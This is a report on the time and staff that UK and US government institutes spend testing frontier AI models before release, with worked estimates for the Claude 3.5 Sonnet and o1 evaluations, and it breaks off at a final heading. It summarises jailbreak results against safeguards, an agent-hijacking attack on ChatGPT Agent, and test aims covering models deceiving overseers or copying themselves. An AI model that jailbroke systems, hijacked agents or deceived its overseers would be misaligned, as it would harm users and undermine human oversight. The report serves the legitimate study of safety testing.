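# How much time and staff governments spend testing frontier AI models before release

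## Who tests frontier models before release, and on what terms

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Since 2024, two government bodies have done this for some of the most capable models. One is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The other is a small centre in the US Commerce Department that has been renamed twice in three years. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give both bodies early access under voluntary agreements. The testers report their findings to the company, which decides what to do about them.

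UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, described frontier AI as general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. "Frontier" also means that they are among the most advanced models of their time. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are chatbots that run on such models. A model that can find faults in a company's own software can also look for holes in someone else's, so its maker cannot list in advance everything users might do with it. This is the basic reason for testing it before millions of people have it.

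### What a government test looks for

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament that November, set out the British government's priorities for its new institute. The first was dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that serve good and bad ends alike, such as helping with hacking, with biological or chemical science, or with acquiring weapons. The next were harms to society, such as biased answers and manipulation, and the safeguards that are supposed to make a model refuse dangerous requests. The last was loss of control, which includes whether a model can deceive the people running it, copy itself, or help to build more powerful AI systems. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still works on most of this, and its current research areas include cyber misuse, safeguards and the ability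 of AI systems to do AI research on their own.

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the US centre. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's research lead explained that a typical question asks how to synthesise a protein, because the same procedure can yield a useful material or a harmful one. The test was meant to study "uplift", the help that a model gives a novice beyond what that person already knows. Scale ran about 30 frontier models through the questions. They answered roughly half correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised a question as dual-use. The test gives only indirect evidence of uplift, since nobody in it tries to make anything.

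Other tests check whether a model's safeguards can be bypassed. In an evaluation released on 30 September 2025, the US centre compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones, partly by using a common "jailbreak", a trick for getting a model past its safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under this attack, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek had already released its models, so this was not pre-deployment testing, but testers can run the same test on an unreleased model. Red-teaming is the practice of having experts try by hand to make a model misbehave or get past its safeguards.

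A model may do poorly on a dangerous task because it lacks the skill or because the testers prompted it badly. DSIT's 2023 list of possible research projects included studying cases where evaluators underestimate what a system can do. The remedy for such underestimates is elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, tools and software around a model so that a test shows what it can do.

Developers run tests of all these kinds themselves. DSIT acknowledged in 2023 that the leading companies did most of the testing of the most advanced models. It wanted a second set of testers because the companies had no common standard of quality and nobody outside could verify their results. It added that some questions, especially about weapons, require secret knowledge that only governments hold. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that a government also needs questions no model has seen,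 because models learn the answers to widely distributed tests.

These are good arguments for independent testing, but a government's verdict is still not final. DSIT conceded that evaluations may not reveal the full limits of a model's capabilities, and said the institute would not label any system "safe".

### Two institutes and five names

The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and then became the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Its first job, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to set up processes for testing the powerful models expected in 2024 before they launched. The government wanted to stop developers "marking their own homework".

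The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change of name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Under the new remit, described in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a team on criminal misuse and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that its work would not change. That is hard to reconcile with the founding document, which listed biased outputs among the things to test, but it is a reasonable description of the tests on hacking, weapons and safeguards, which take up most of the discussion of frontier models. UK AISI remains a research organisation inside DSIT. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has been its interim director since September 2025.

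The American body, like the British one, dates from autumn 2023. It grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement-science agency. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

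The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed a newly chosen director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, served for about three months. Fall's resignation, confirmed on 20 July, left the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November it still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was acting director.

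CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments in the same period. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026, in a story that also ran as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to halt the public assessments while the administration implemented a new executive order on AI. The Journal's unnamed sources said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally. Five months later the halt was still in place, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and members of Congress had been asking about it since August. Evidence on American testing after June 2026 therefore comes mostly from developers' own documents and press reports, and a gap in the public record no longer implies that no test took place.

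It is also unclear who directs the testers. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. In November, two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources. Critics told AP that political appointees might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money than its $10 million a year.

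### What the companies have agreed to

NIST announced the American agreements in two rounds, the first on 29 August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with what was then US AISI. Under the terms given in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models from each company before and after public release, and the two sides would research how to measure and reduce risks together. US AISI also planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, in close collaboration with its British counterpart, which is how the two governments came to test the same models jointly later that year. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

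Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the older agreements as well, and a spokesperson told Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* contains more detail than the 2024 announcement did:

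- Developers frequently supply versions of a model with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure what it is able to do without its refusals getting in the way.
- Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and they give regular feedback through a task force of national-security experts.
- The agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

NIST also stated that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Pre-release tests probably make up only part of that total, because the preceding sentence of the announcement mentions them together with post-release assessments and other research. White House officials later told CAISI to take the announcement down.

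Neither announcement sets a minimum number of days for testing or requires a company to wait for the results or act on them. The British arrangements are voluntary too. UK AISI has pre-deployment access to leading models, but under its founding document it "is not a regulator" and is not responsible for release decisions. In the United States, nobody at the AI companies or in the federal government is legally obliged to listen to CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026). Congress has not written the centre's responsibilities into law, although the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, would do so.

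Neither institute can block a release, but a government can hold up a model by other means, as the American government did in 2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline, and Transformer's reporting suggests that CAISI's findings had little influence compared with the views of the president's advisers and several business leaders.

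AP's comparison with car safety shows how unusual the arrangement is. Federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set standards for manufacturers, whereas government testers of AI models depend on the developers for access. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked AP what role government testing plays at all if the largest companies are also setting up internal evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. The best answer is probably still the one from 2023, that some tests need classified knowledge and some findings need a tester whom the company does not pay. Government testers can fill that role only as long as companies keep giving them access.

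### Measuring the effort

The access window is the number of days between the testers' first access to a model and its release. A person-week is one person working full time for one week, so five testers working for two weeks use ten person-weeks, as do ten testers working for one. An institute with a short access window can assign more people to a model, but some work can't be sped up this way. For example, an experiment that takes three weeks to run won't fit into a two-week window.

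The third term is which models a government would have to test. Laws can define these by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies, and current laws use thresholds such as 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before any testing.

In May 2026 Axios noted reports that the Trump administration was considering "pre-clearance" of new models, but the executive order that followed asked only for voluntary review. Requiring government approval before release would keep each model off the market until testing was finished, so whether such a rule could work depends on how many models an institute can assess in a year at a given depth.

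## What the testers did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1

Two technical reports from late 2024 describe, task by task, how US AISI and UK AISI tested a model before its release. The November report covers an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. The December report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests on both models, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. They gave each company their initial findings before its model was released.

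The reports total about 80 pages. They include task counts, attempt counts and time limits, which are enough to estimate roughly how much of the work computers did and how much required people.

### The procedure

In most of the tests, the model acted as an agent, meaning a program that works towards a goal over many steps using software tools. The testers' software sends the model a prompt containing the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with an action, usually a command to run. The software runs the command in an isolated Linux environment, adds the output to the record and sends the updated prompt to the model. This continues until the model solves the task or reaches a limit. Each reply counts as one message.

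This arrangement is fragile. If the model writes a command in slightly the wrong format, the software can't run it and the attempt may fail. Much of the procedure was a search for faults of this kind. For o1 it had five steps:

1. Staff ran preliminary versions of the tests on a "development set" of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for anything that held the model back.
2. They adjusted the prompts and the test environments.
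3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. Some faults remained, so they went back to the practice tasks and made more changes.
5. They ran the full set again, reviewed the results and wrote up their findings.

The testers needed only one full run for Claude. Staff then reviewed the results and wrote the report, fixing a small number of bugs in the test tasks as they went.

o1 needed the extra round because the early version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff changed the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from an error, but this probably didn't solve the whole problem. One UK AISI test, Bugged Tools, requires the model to work with software tools that may be faulty. US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, while o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September, succeeded in 73%. They did not explain the gap. It seems unlikely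 that the newer model was that much worse at the task itself, so leftover trouble with tool calls is a plausible cause. The institutes warned that a version of o1 better optimised for tool use might score higher on many of the evaluations.

The practice tasks had to differ from the scored tasks. Testers who tune their prompts on the tasks they later score can overestimate a model, according to UK AISI's October 2024 essay *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The separation was not perfect. UK AISI found some severe errors only after running its full cyber suite on Claude: one tool kept timing out, and the prompt left out the name of the machine Claude was supposed to attack. Fixing these errors raised Claude's performance. In other cases, Claude found the right answer but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous. Staff picked out those answers by hand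 and counted them as correct.

### The tests

The institutes tested both models in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. On Claude they also tested safeguards.

| Area and tester | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, US AISI (Cybench) | 40 challenges, 10 attempts each, up to 100 messages per attempt | The same |
| Hacking, UK AISI (own suite) | 47 challenges, 10 attempts each; an expert also worked through 3 challenges with the model | 47 challenges, 10 attempts each |
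| Biology, US AISI (LAB-Bench) | 1,166 questions in five sets | The same questions, 200 of them also without multiple-choice options |
| Biology, UK AISI | Not published | Not published |
| AI development, US AISI (MLAgentBench) | 9 tasks, 5 attempts each, up to 60 messages | 9 tasks, 10 attempts each, up to 100 messages or 120 minutes of tool time |
| Software, AI development and reasoning, UK AISI | About 1,800 attempts | About 11,300 attempts |
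| Safeguards, both institutes | Jailbreak tests | None |

Cybench is a public benchmark that takes its challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions. The model has to break into a system or program and find a hidden string of text, the "flag", so scoring is easy to automate. The fastest human team took a few minutes on some challenges and almost 25 hours on one. o1 solved 45% of the challenges in at least one of its ten attempts, and the best comparison model solved 35%. o1 solved every challenge that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. In the earlier round, Claude solved 32.5%, slightly less than the best comparison model, but the difference was smaller than the measurement error.

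UK AISI wrote 32 of its 47 hacking challenges privately, partly so that the answers would not be in the models' training data. Its experts rated the difficulty of each one. An "apprentice" challenge, for example, requires the skills of someone with one to three years of professional experience. The Claude report has Claude solving 36% of the challenges at this level, and the o1 report has the same model solving 46%. The suite had only 13 or 14 apprentice challenges, so one more solved task moves the score by about seven points. With so few tasks, a small change to the setup can change the ranking of two models. (By the time of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models were completing such tasks half the time on average.)

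LAB-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions about practical biology, such as how to correct a laboratory protocol or read a DNA sequence. For two of the five question sets, US AISI gave the models a programming environment with biology software, because the human experts in the comparison had also used tools. With these tools, Claude scored slightly better than the experts on the sequence questions, and o1 approached their level. UK AISI also tested both models in biology but published nothing about it, so the public record understates the work done.

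In MLAgentBench, the model has to improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning program, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. US AISI left out four of the thirteen tasks, rewrote the instructions for the others so the model would waste less time, and added scripts that check whether a submission has the correct format. Claude averaged 57% and o1 48% on a scale from no improvement (0%) to the best human result (100%). The two rounds had different limits, so these figures are not directly comparable.

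In its software and reasoning tests, UK AISI ran about 1,800 attempts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11,300 on o1, but the work did not grow sixfold. The Bugged Tools test accounts for 10,000 of the attempts on o1, up from 1,000 on Claude, and a computer scores them automatically. The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort because running one easy test ten times as often takes staff almost no extra time.

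### Safeguard tests on Claude

Both institutes attacked Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks that were already public or that UK AISI had developed earlier. US AISI used requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts covering cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and other illegal activities. Without a jailbreak, 98% of Claude's responses got the lowest score on a five-point helpfulness scale, but under each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored four or five. UK AISI's main attack, which it had tuned on the previous version of Claude, got the new version to comply with 78% of HarmBench requests on a single try and 98% within five tries.

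Running these attacks takes little human effort, but scoring them takes a lot. Scoring an answer means judging whether it would help someone do harm, and each institute used a language model as the grader. US AISI's first grader gave top marks to answers that staff considered not very helpful, so staff graded 50 examples by hand and kept changing the grader until it came closer to their judgement. The final version matched the staff score exactly on 32 of the 50 examples and was within one point on 47.

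UK AISI staff checked their grader by reading at least 80 responses that the grader had marked as compliant for each combination of model, dataset and attack. They tried the main attack on two models with two sets of harmful requests, so checking that attack alone meant reading at least 320 responses. They also read every sample from AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents.

Neither institute reported testing o1's safeguards, and neither explained why. The version they received lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release, so they would have learned little about the product from a jailbreak test. Testers need something close to the final version of a model for such tests, and that usually exists only shortly before release.

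### Machine time: a worked example

The Cybench test had 40 challenges, with ten attempts at each and up to 100 messages per attempt, so it took at most 40,000 messages per model.

The actual number of messages was lower, because an attempt ended as soon as the model submitted the correct flag. o1 succeeded in 138 of its 400 attempts (34.5%). The other 262 ran to the limit and used 26,200 messages. o1 therefore used between about 26,000 and 40,000 messages in total, and the calculation below uses the upper figure.

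US AISI did not publish how long a message took on Cybench, so any figure is an assumption. A message includes the model's reply and the command that follows. Thirty seconds is a reasonable guess if most commands finished quickly. But a command could run for up to 180 seconds before the software cut it off. If every command ran that long and each reply took another 30 seconds, a message would take 210 seconds.

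A third case is MLAgentBench, the only test for which US AISI published real timings. US AISI and UK AISI reported that in the Claude round most attempts finished within four hours, and that models used between 37 and 40 messages on average. An attempt that took the full four hours and about 40 messages would have averaged six minutes per message. Cybench commands had a much shorter time limit, so six minutes is a high estimate for Cybench.

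The number of attempts run at the same time matters just as much. US AISI ran Cybench with Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. According to Inspect's *Parallelism*, the software is designed to run many attempts in parallel. It currently allows up to 100 simultaneous connections per model by default, according to Inspect's *Model Concurrency*, and the main constraint is how many requests developers accept. The institutes did not report how many attempts they ran at once in 2024, so the table uses 10 and 50.

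| Time per message | One model, one attempt at a time | One model, 10 at a time | One model, 50 at a time | Five models in turn, 50 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 333 hours | 33 hours | 7 hours | 33 hours |
| 210 seconds | 2,333 hours | 233 hours | 47 hours | 233 hours |
| 6 minutes | 4,000 hours | 400 hours | 80 hours | 400 hours |

The last column covers five models because US AISI compared o1 with both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o. With the same limits for each model, the maximum rises to 200,000 messages, from 160,000 for the Claude tests, which had three comparison models. On the most favourable assumptions in the table, testing one model takes an evening and testing all five takes a day and a half. On the least favourable, testing all five takes almost 17 days, even with 50 attempts running at once.

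The comparison models are less of a burden than this suggests. They were already public, so testers could run them before, during or after the access window for o1, although three of the five models came from OpenAI and may have shared a request limit. UK AISI periodically runs its tests on public models and keeps the results. But improvements to the agent make old results less comparable. GPT-4o's average Cybench success rate was 19% in the Claude report and 21% in the o1 report, and Claude's rose from 26.5% to 29.8%, which suggests that US AISI reran both models for the second report.

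The second full run doubles o1's share of the testing time. At 30 seconds per message, with 50 attempts running at once, the two runs take about 13 hours.

Running attempts in parallel saves only so much time, because the messages within each attempt must run in sequence. At 30 seconds each, 100 messages take 50 minutes however many computers are available. An MLAgentBench attempt could take longer. In the Claude round, a model could use 60 messages with up to ten minutes of tool time each, so one attempt could last ten hours, not counting the model's replies. In the o1 round, US AISI doubled the number of attempts to 90 but capped tool time at two hours per attempt. The maximum total tool time was therefore 180 hours, or about two hours if all 90 attempts ran at once.

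Testers can also save time by allowing fewer messages, but they can then miss some of a model's abilities. Halving the Cybench limit from 100 messages to 50 would have lowered Claude's score by less than one percentage point. But only the longer test could have shown that o1 kept solving new challenges with more messages after the other models had levelled off.

Cost sometimes limited the testing. US AISI found that o1 matched human experts on 33 questions about cloning DNA when testers used its most common answer from 20 tries per question. US AISI did not repeat this on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost of running 12,000 tries per model.

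### Work that waits on people

With enough parallel runs, the automated tests could probably finish in a few days. The rest of the procedure depends on staff, and adding people speeds up only some of it.

The time and staff needed for elicitation are the hardest to predict. Before the full run, someone has to read the logs, work out why the agent failed, change something and try again. US AISI ran several such trials for LAB-Bench and found recurring mistakes, such as the agent entering text that its programming tool couldn't read properly. More staff can read more logs, but each round must wait for the previous one to finish, and nobody knows in advance how many rounds a model will need. Claude needed one before the full run and o1 needed two.

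UK AISI also lists fine-tuning, which is additional training on a particular kind of task, as one way to find out what a model can do, but neither joint report describes any. On the software tasks, UK AISI fixed only serious errors and did not otherwise try to raise scores. On the hacking tasks, it tried only one type of agent. The institutes therefore made only a modest effort to draw out the models' abilities, and the scores are better read as a lower bound on what a determined user could get the models to do.

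Hands-on testing goes only as fast as the expert doing it. When Claude failed a hacking challenge on its own, a UK AISI expert gave it hints, or watched each step and edited or corrected its output, to find out how much help it needed. In one challenge, Claude found two of the three vulnerabilities but couldn't exploit the third, even with hints. In another, it found every device on a network and made a correct plan but couldn't carry it out. In the third, it failed to write a working attack even after the expert supplied the strategy and some skeleton code. Automated scoring would have counted all three as failures. UK AISI did not report any such sessions with o1, and wrote that given more time, manual probing would have produced more insight.

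Outside experts also helped test o1. Experts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) read transcripts of o1 and the comparison models working on Cybench, and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and how the models might do in real operations. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes did not report how many experts took part or how much they read. If one expert spent ten minutes on each of o1's 400 Cybench transcripts, reading them all would take 67 hours, compared with about seven hours for the machines to produce them in the favourable case above.

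US AISI gave this help a formal basis on 20 November 2024, between the two reports, when it set up a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as coming from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The testing centre's own staff numbers don't include the hours these experts spend on a model.

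UK AISI also used outside labour. Specialists helped write its private hacking challenges, and the Home Office advised on the wording of its requests about criminal activity. Just over half of its software and reasoning task families came from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do.

The testers therefore do much of the work before they have the model. UK AISI designs and reviews its tests and drafts the form of the report in advance, so that staff can start as soon as access begins. It also restricts who may know about an exercise, using code names for companies and tests and a named list for each group. These precautions protect the developer's secrets but make it harder to add staff at short notice.

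UK AISI estimated in *Early lessons* that purely automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. Manual elicitation and expert red-teaming take longer. The published reports still contain errors that more checking would probably have caught. The Claude report gives the model's release date as 10 October in one place and 22 October in another. The o1 report's summary gives o1's success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks as 46%, while the detailed results and the public announcement give 36%. US AISI and UK AISI also disclosed that some of UK AISI's software tasks did not run the intended number of times on Claude, and that they may have counted some technical faults as failures by the model. These problems don't overturn the main findings, but they are what one would expect from a small team working to a deadline.

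### What the institutes wrote about time

Both reports say the tests took place during a "limited period" of access before public release. The announcements, including US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, call the findings preliminary and attribute this partly to "a limited time period with finite resources".

In the o1 report, the institutes also wrote that "clearer conclusions could be reached with evaluations that take place over a longer period", with more resources, more agent designs and monitoring of the model after release. UK AISI added that time constraints kept it from assessing the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities. US AISI wanted laboratory studies in which people carry out practical biology tasks with the model's help, since a multiple-choice test can't show whether the model makes a real difference. It also suggested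 spending more time developing jailbreaks to test safeguards. After the Claude test, the institutes planned more extensive tests on the released model.

Neither the technical reports nor the announcements state when access began, how many weeks it lasted or how many people worked on the tests. They describe the testers as "expert engineers, scientists, and subject matter specialists" from both institutes.

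## How many weeks testers get

Although the start of access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 is unknown, other public dates limit how long it can have lasted.

### What the dates of 2024 allow

NIST announced US AISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, so US AISI could have had access to it under the agreement for at most 54 days, or just under eight weeks. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, so the maximum for that model was 98 days, or fourteen weeks.

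The second figure is too loose to be very useful. If US AISI began work on o1 only after Anthropic released Claude, it had at most 44 days, just over six weeks. But that timing is a guess, and the centre may well have put some staff on o1 while others were finishing the Claude report.

The actual testing periods were probably much shorter than these maximums. A developer has to finish most of a model's training before the model is worth testing, and nothing suggests that Anthropic had the new Claude ready on the day of the announcement.

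UK AISI estimated that purely automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Both institutes gave Anthropic initial findings before the release, so they needed at least about a week to test Claude. o1 needed a second round of adjustments and a second full run, so its minimum is closer to two weeks. The testers therefore had between one and eight weeks for Claude, and between two and six for o1 if the guess about scheduling is right.

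These upper limits apply only to US testing. UK AISI did not depend on the August agreements, so it could have received either model earlier.

Outsiders can't tell from the publication dates how long testing lasted. The joint report on Claude came out 28 days after the model's release, and the one on o1 came out 13 days after that model's release. Some testing may have continued in that time, especially of the comparison models, which were already public, but staff also had to write and check about 80 pages.

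In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public because of its hacking skills. UK AISI released its findings on the model six days later, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times story republished by The Indian Express. The institute may have had the model for weeks beforehand, or it may have done most of the work in those six days.

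### What developers have said about access since

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced technology, asked developers in a survey for the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before a release. The possible answers were less than one week, or more than one, two, three or five weeks. OpenAI, which answered about the testing of its o3 model, chose "more than two weeks". Each company could choose only one answer, so OpenAI presumably meant between two and three weeks.

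This gives a tighter upper limit on testing time than the 2024 dates do. OpenAI listed five outside testers of o3, made up of two government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI, and three private organisations. Of the private testers, METR measured how well the model works on its own, Apollo Research looked for deception, and Pattern Labs tested hacking. If none of the five had more than three weeks, neither government institute did. OpenAI didn't say which tester had the longest access, so we can't tell from its answer whether governments get more time than private testers.

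This figure calls for caution because it comes from OpenAI itself and because the word "continuous" could exclude a tester whose access came in several separate periods. That may have happened here, since OpenAI gave testers early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates.

OpenAI also capped the number of requests outside testers could send, though the cap was higher than for ordinary customers. A cap limits how many attempts testers can run in parallel, and in the Cybench estimates, the number of parallel attempts determined whether testing took a few hours or several days. Testers may therefore get less done in three weeks under a tight cap than in two weeks without one.

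Testers are not entirely free to criticize these conditions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that results from pre-release testing are confidential or need its approval to be published, and that it has the final say on what goes into its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each model. Evaluators may publish independently about tests they run after release.

The other two companies in this part of the survey gave less detail. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, chose "more than three weeks" but preferred not to name its testers. xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing of dangerous capabilities before release.

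Access can last much longer when it isn't tied to a launch. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI was building against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer, in July and GPT-5 in August. Only the months are public, which implies between one and three months of access before ChatGPT Agent and between two and four before GPT-5.

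The long period let UK AISI and OpenAI work in rounds. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. They met roughly once a week, and UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, finding an attack that got past the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. A tester who gets a finished product for two weeks can report weaknesses but will rarely be able to check whether the fixes work.

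CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows that extra time can also let testers correct their first conclusions. CAISI had early access, which OpenAI said helped the team understand how the system was built, and it later attacked the released product. It found two security flaws and at first thought they were useless to an attacker. After more analysis, it combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

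Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, is at the other extreme. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, within "a brief initial testing window", but did not give the number of days. It later disclosed that it had moved staff in the month before launch to double the number of people working on safeguards. If the safeguards were still changing that late, outside testers could have had at most a few weeks with anything close to the final version.

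The table below lists these figures. Where a row has a range, nobody has published the exact number, and the range comes from dates or from the survey's answer categories.

| Model | Tester | Time before public release | Did anyone call it short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government testers** | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | US AISI | About 1 to 8 weeks | Yes, the testers |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | UK AISI | Not stated | Yes, the testers |
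| o1, December 2024 | US AISI | About 2 to 6 weeks; 14 at the very most | Yes, the testers |
| o1, December 2024 | UK AISI | Not stated | Yes, the testers |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | UK AISI (safeguards) | 1 to 3 months | No |
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | "Early access", length not stated | OpenAI called the work preliminary |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | UK AISI (safeguards) | 2 to 4 months | No |
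| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | UK AISI (safeguards) | Not stated | Yes, Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | CAISI | 9 to 37 days of limited preview, plus any earlier access | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None | Not applicable |
| **Government and private testers together** | | | |
| o3 | Five testers; longest access of any | 2 to 3 weeks | No |
| **Testers not named** | | | |
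| Zhipu AI's model | Undisclosed | 3 to 5 weeks | No |

Developers also describe outside testing in hours, which can't be converted into calendar weeks without knowing how many people took part. Anthropic wrote that its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults, produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours, or about 25 forty-hour weeks of work for one person.

### The order of June 2026

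The first official figure for the length of a government test came on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The order set the period at "up to 30 days", down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

Under the order, the developer of a "covered frontier model" gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", according to the text quoted in LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. The government and the developer work together to choose those partners. Agencies including the Treasury, the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency develop a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability, which they use to decide whether a model is capable enough to be covered. A developer can ask about a model that is still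 in development.

Thirty days is therefore a maximum, and a developer that gives testers a model for only three days still complies. The scheme is also voluntary. Trump added that nobody should read the order as creating a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models.

The 30 days run until trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. Government testers could keep working in between, so they might have more than 30 days before the public release. If a developer releases a model directly to the public, testers don't get this extra time.

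Two accounts of the draft agree that the period was 90 days but disagree on whether it was mandatory. LaCasse treated it as voluntary, like the final one. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described it as a mandatory review, with formal authority for the government to evaluate models. If The Next Web is right, the final order made the review voluntary as well as cutting it to 30 days.

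The order left the details to a framework that officials had to finish by 1 August, and they met the deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as assessments of what a model can do in a cyberattack. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

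The administration then told a handful of companies that it would not publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News asked about it on 10 September. By then, OpenAI had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the process "productive". The administration later declined to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

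The public therefore can't check whether the framework sets a minimum number of days or what happens if testers need more. Developers the White House didn't brief can't either, and Semafor's sources worried that these firms might stay out because they don't know what they would be joining.

### Thirty days or ninety

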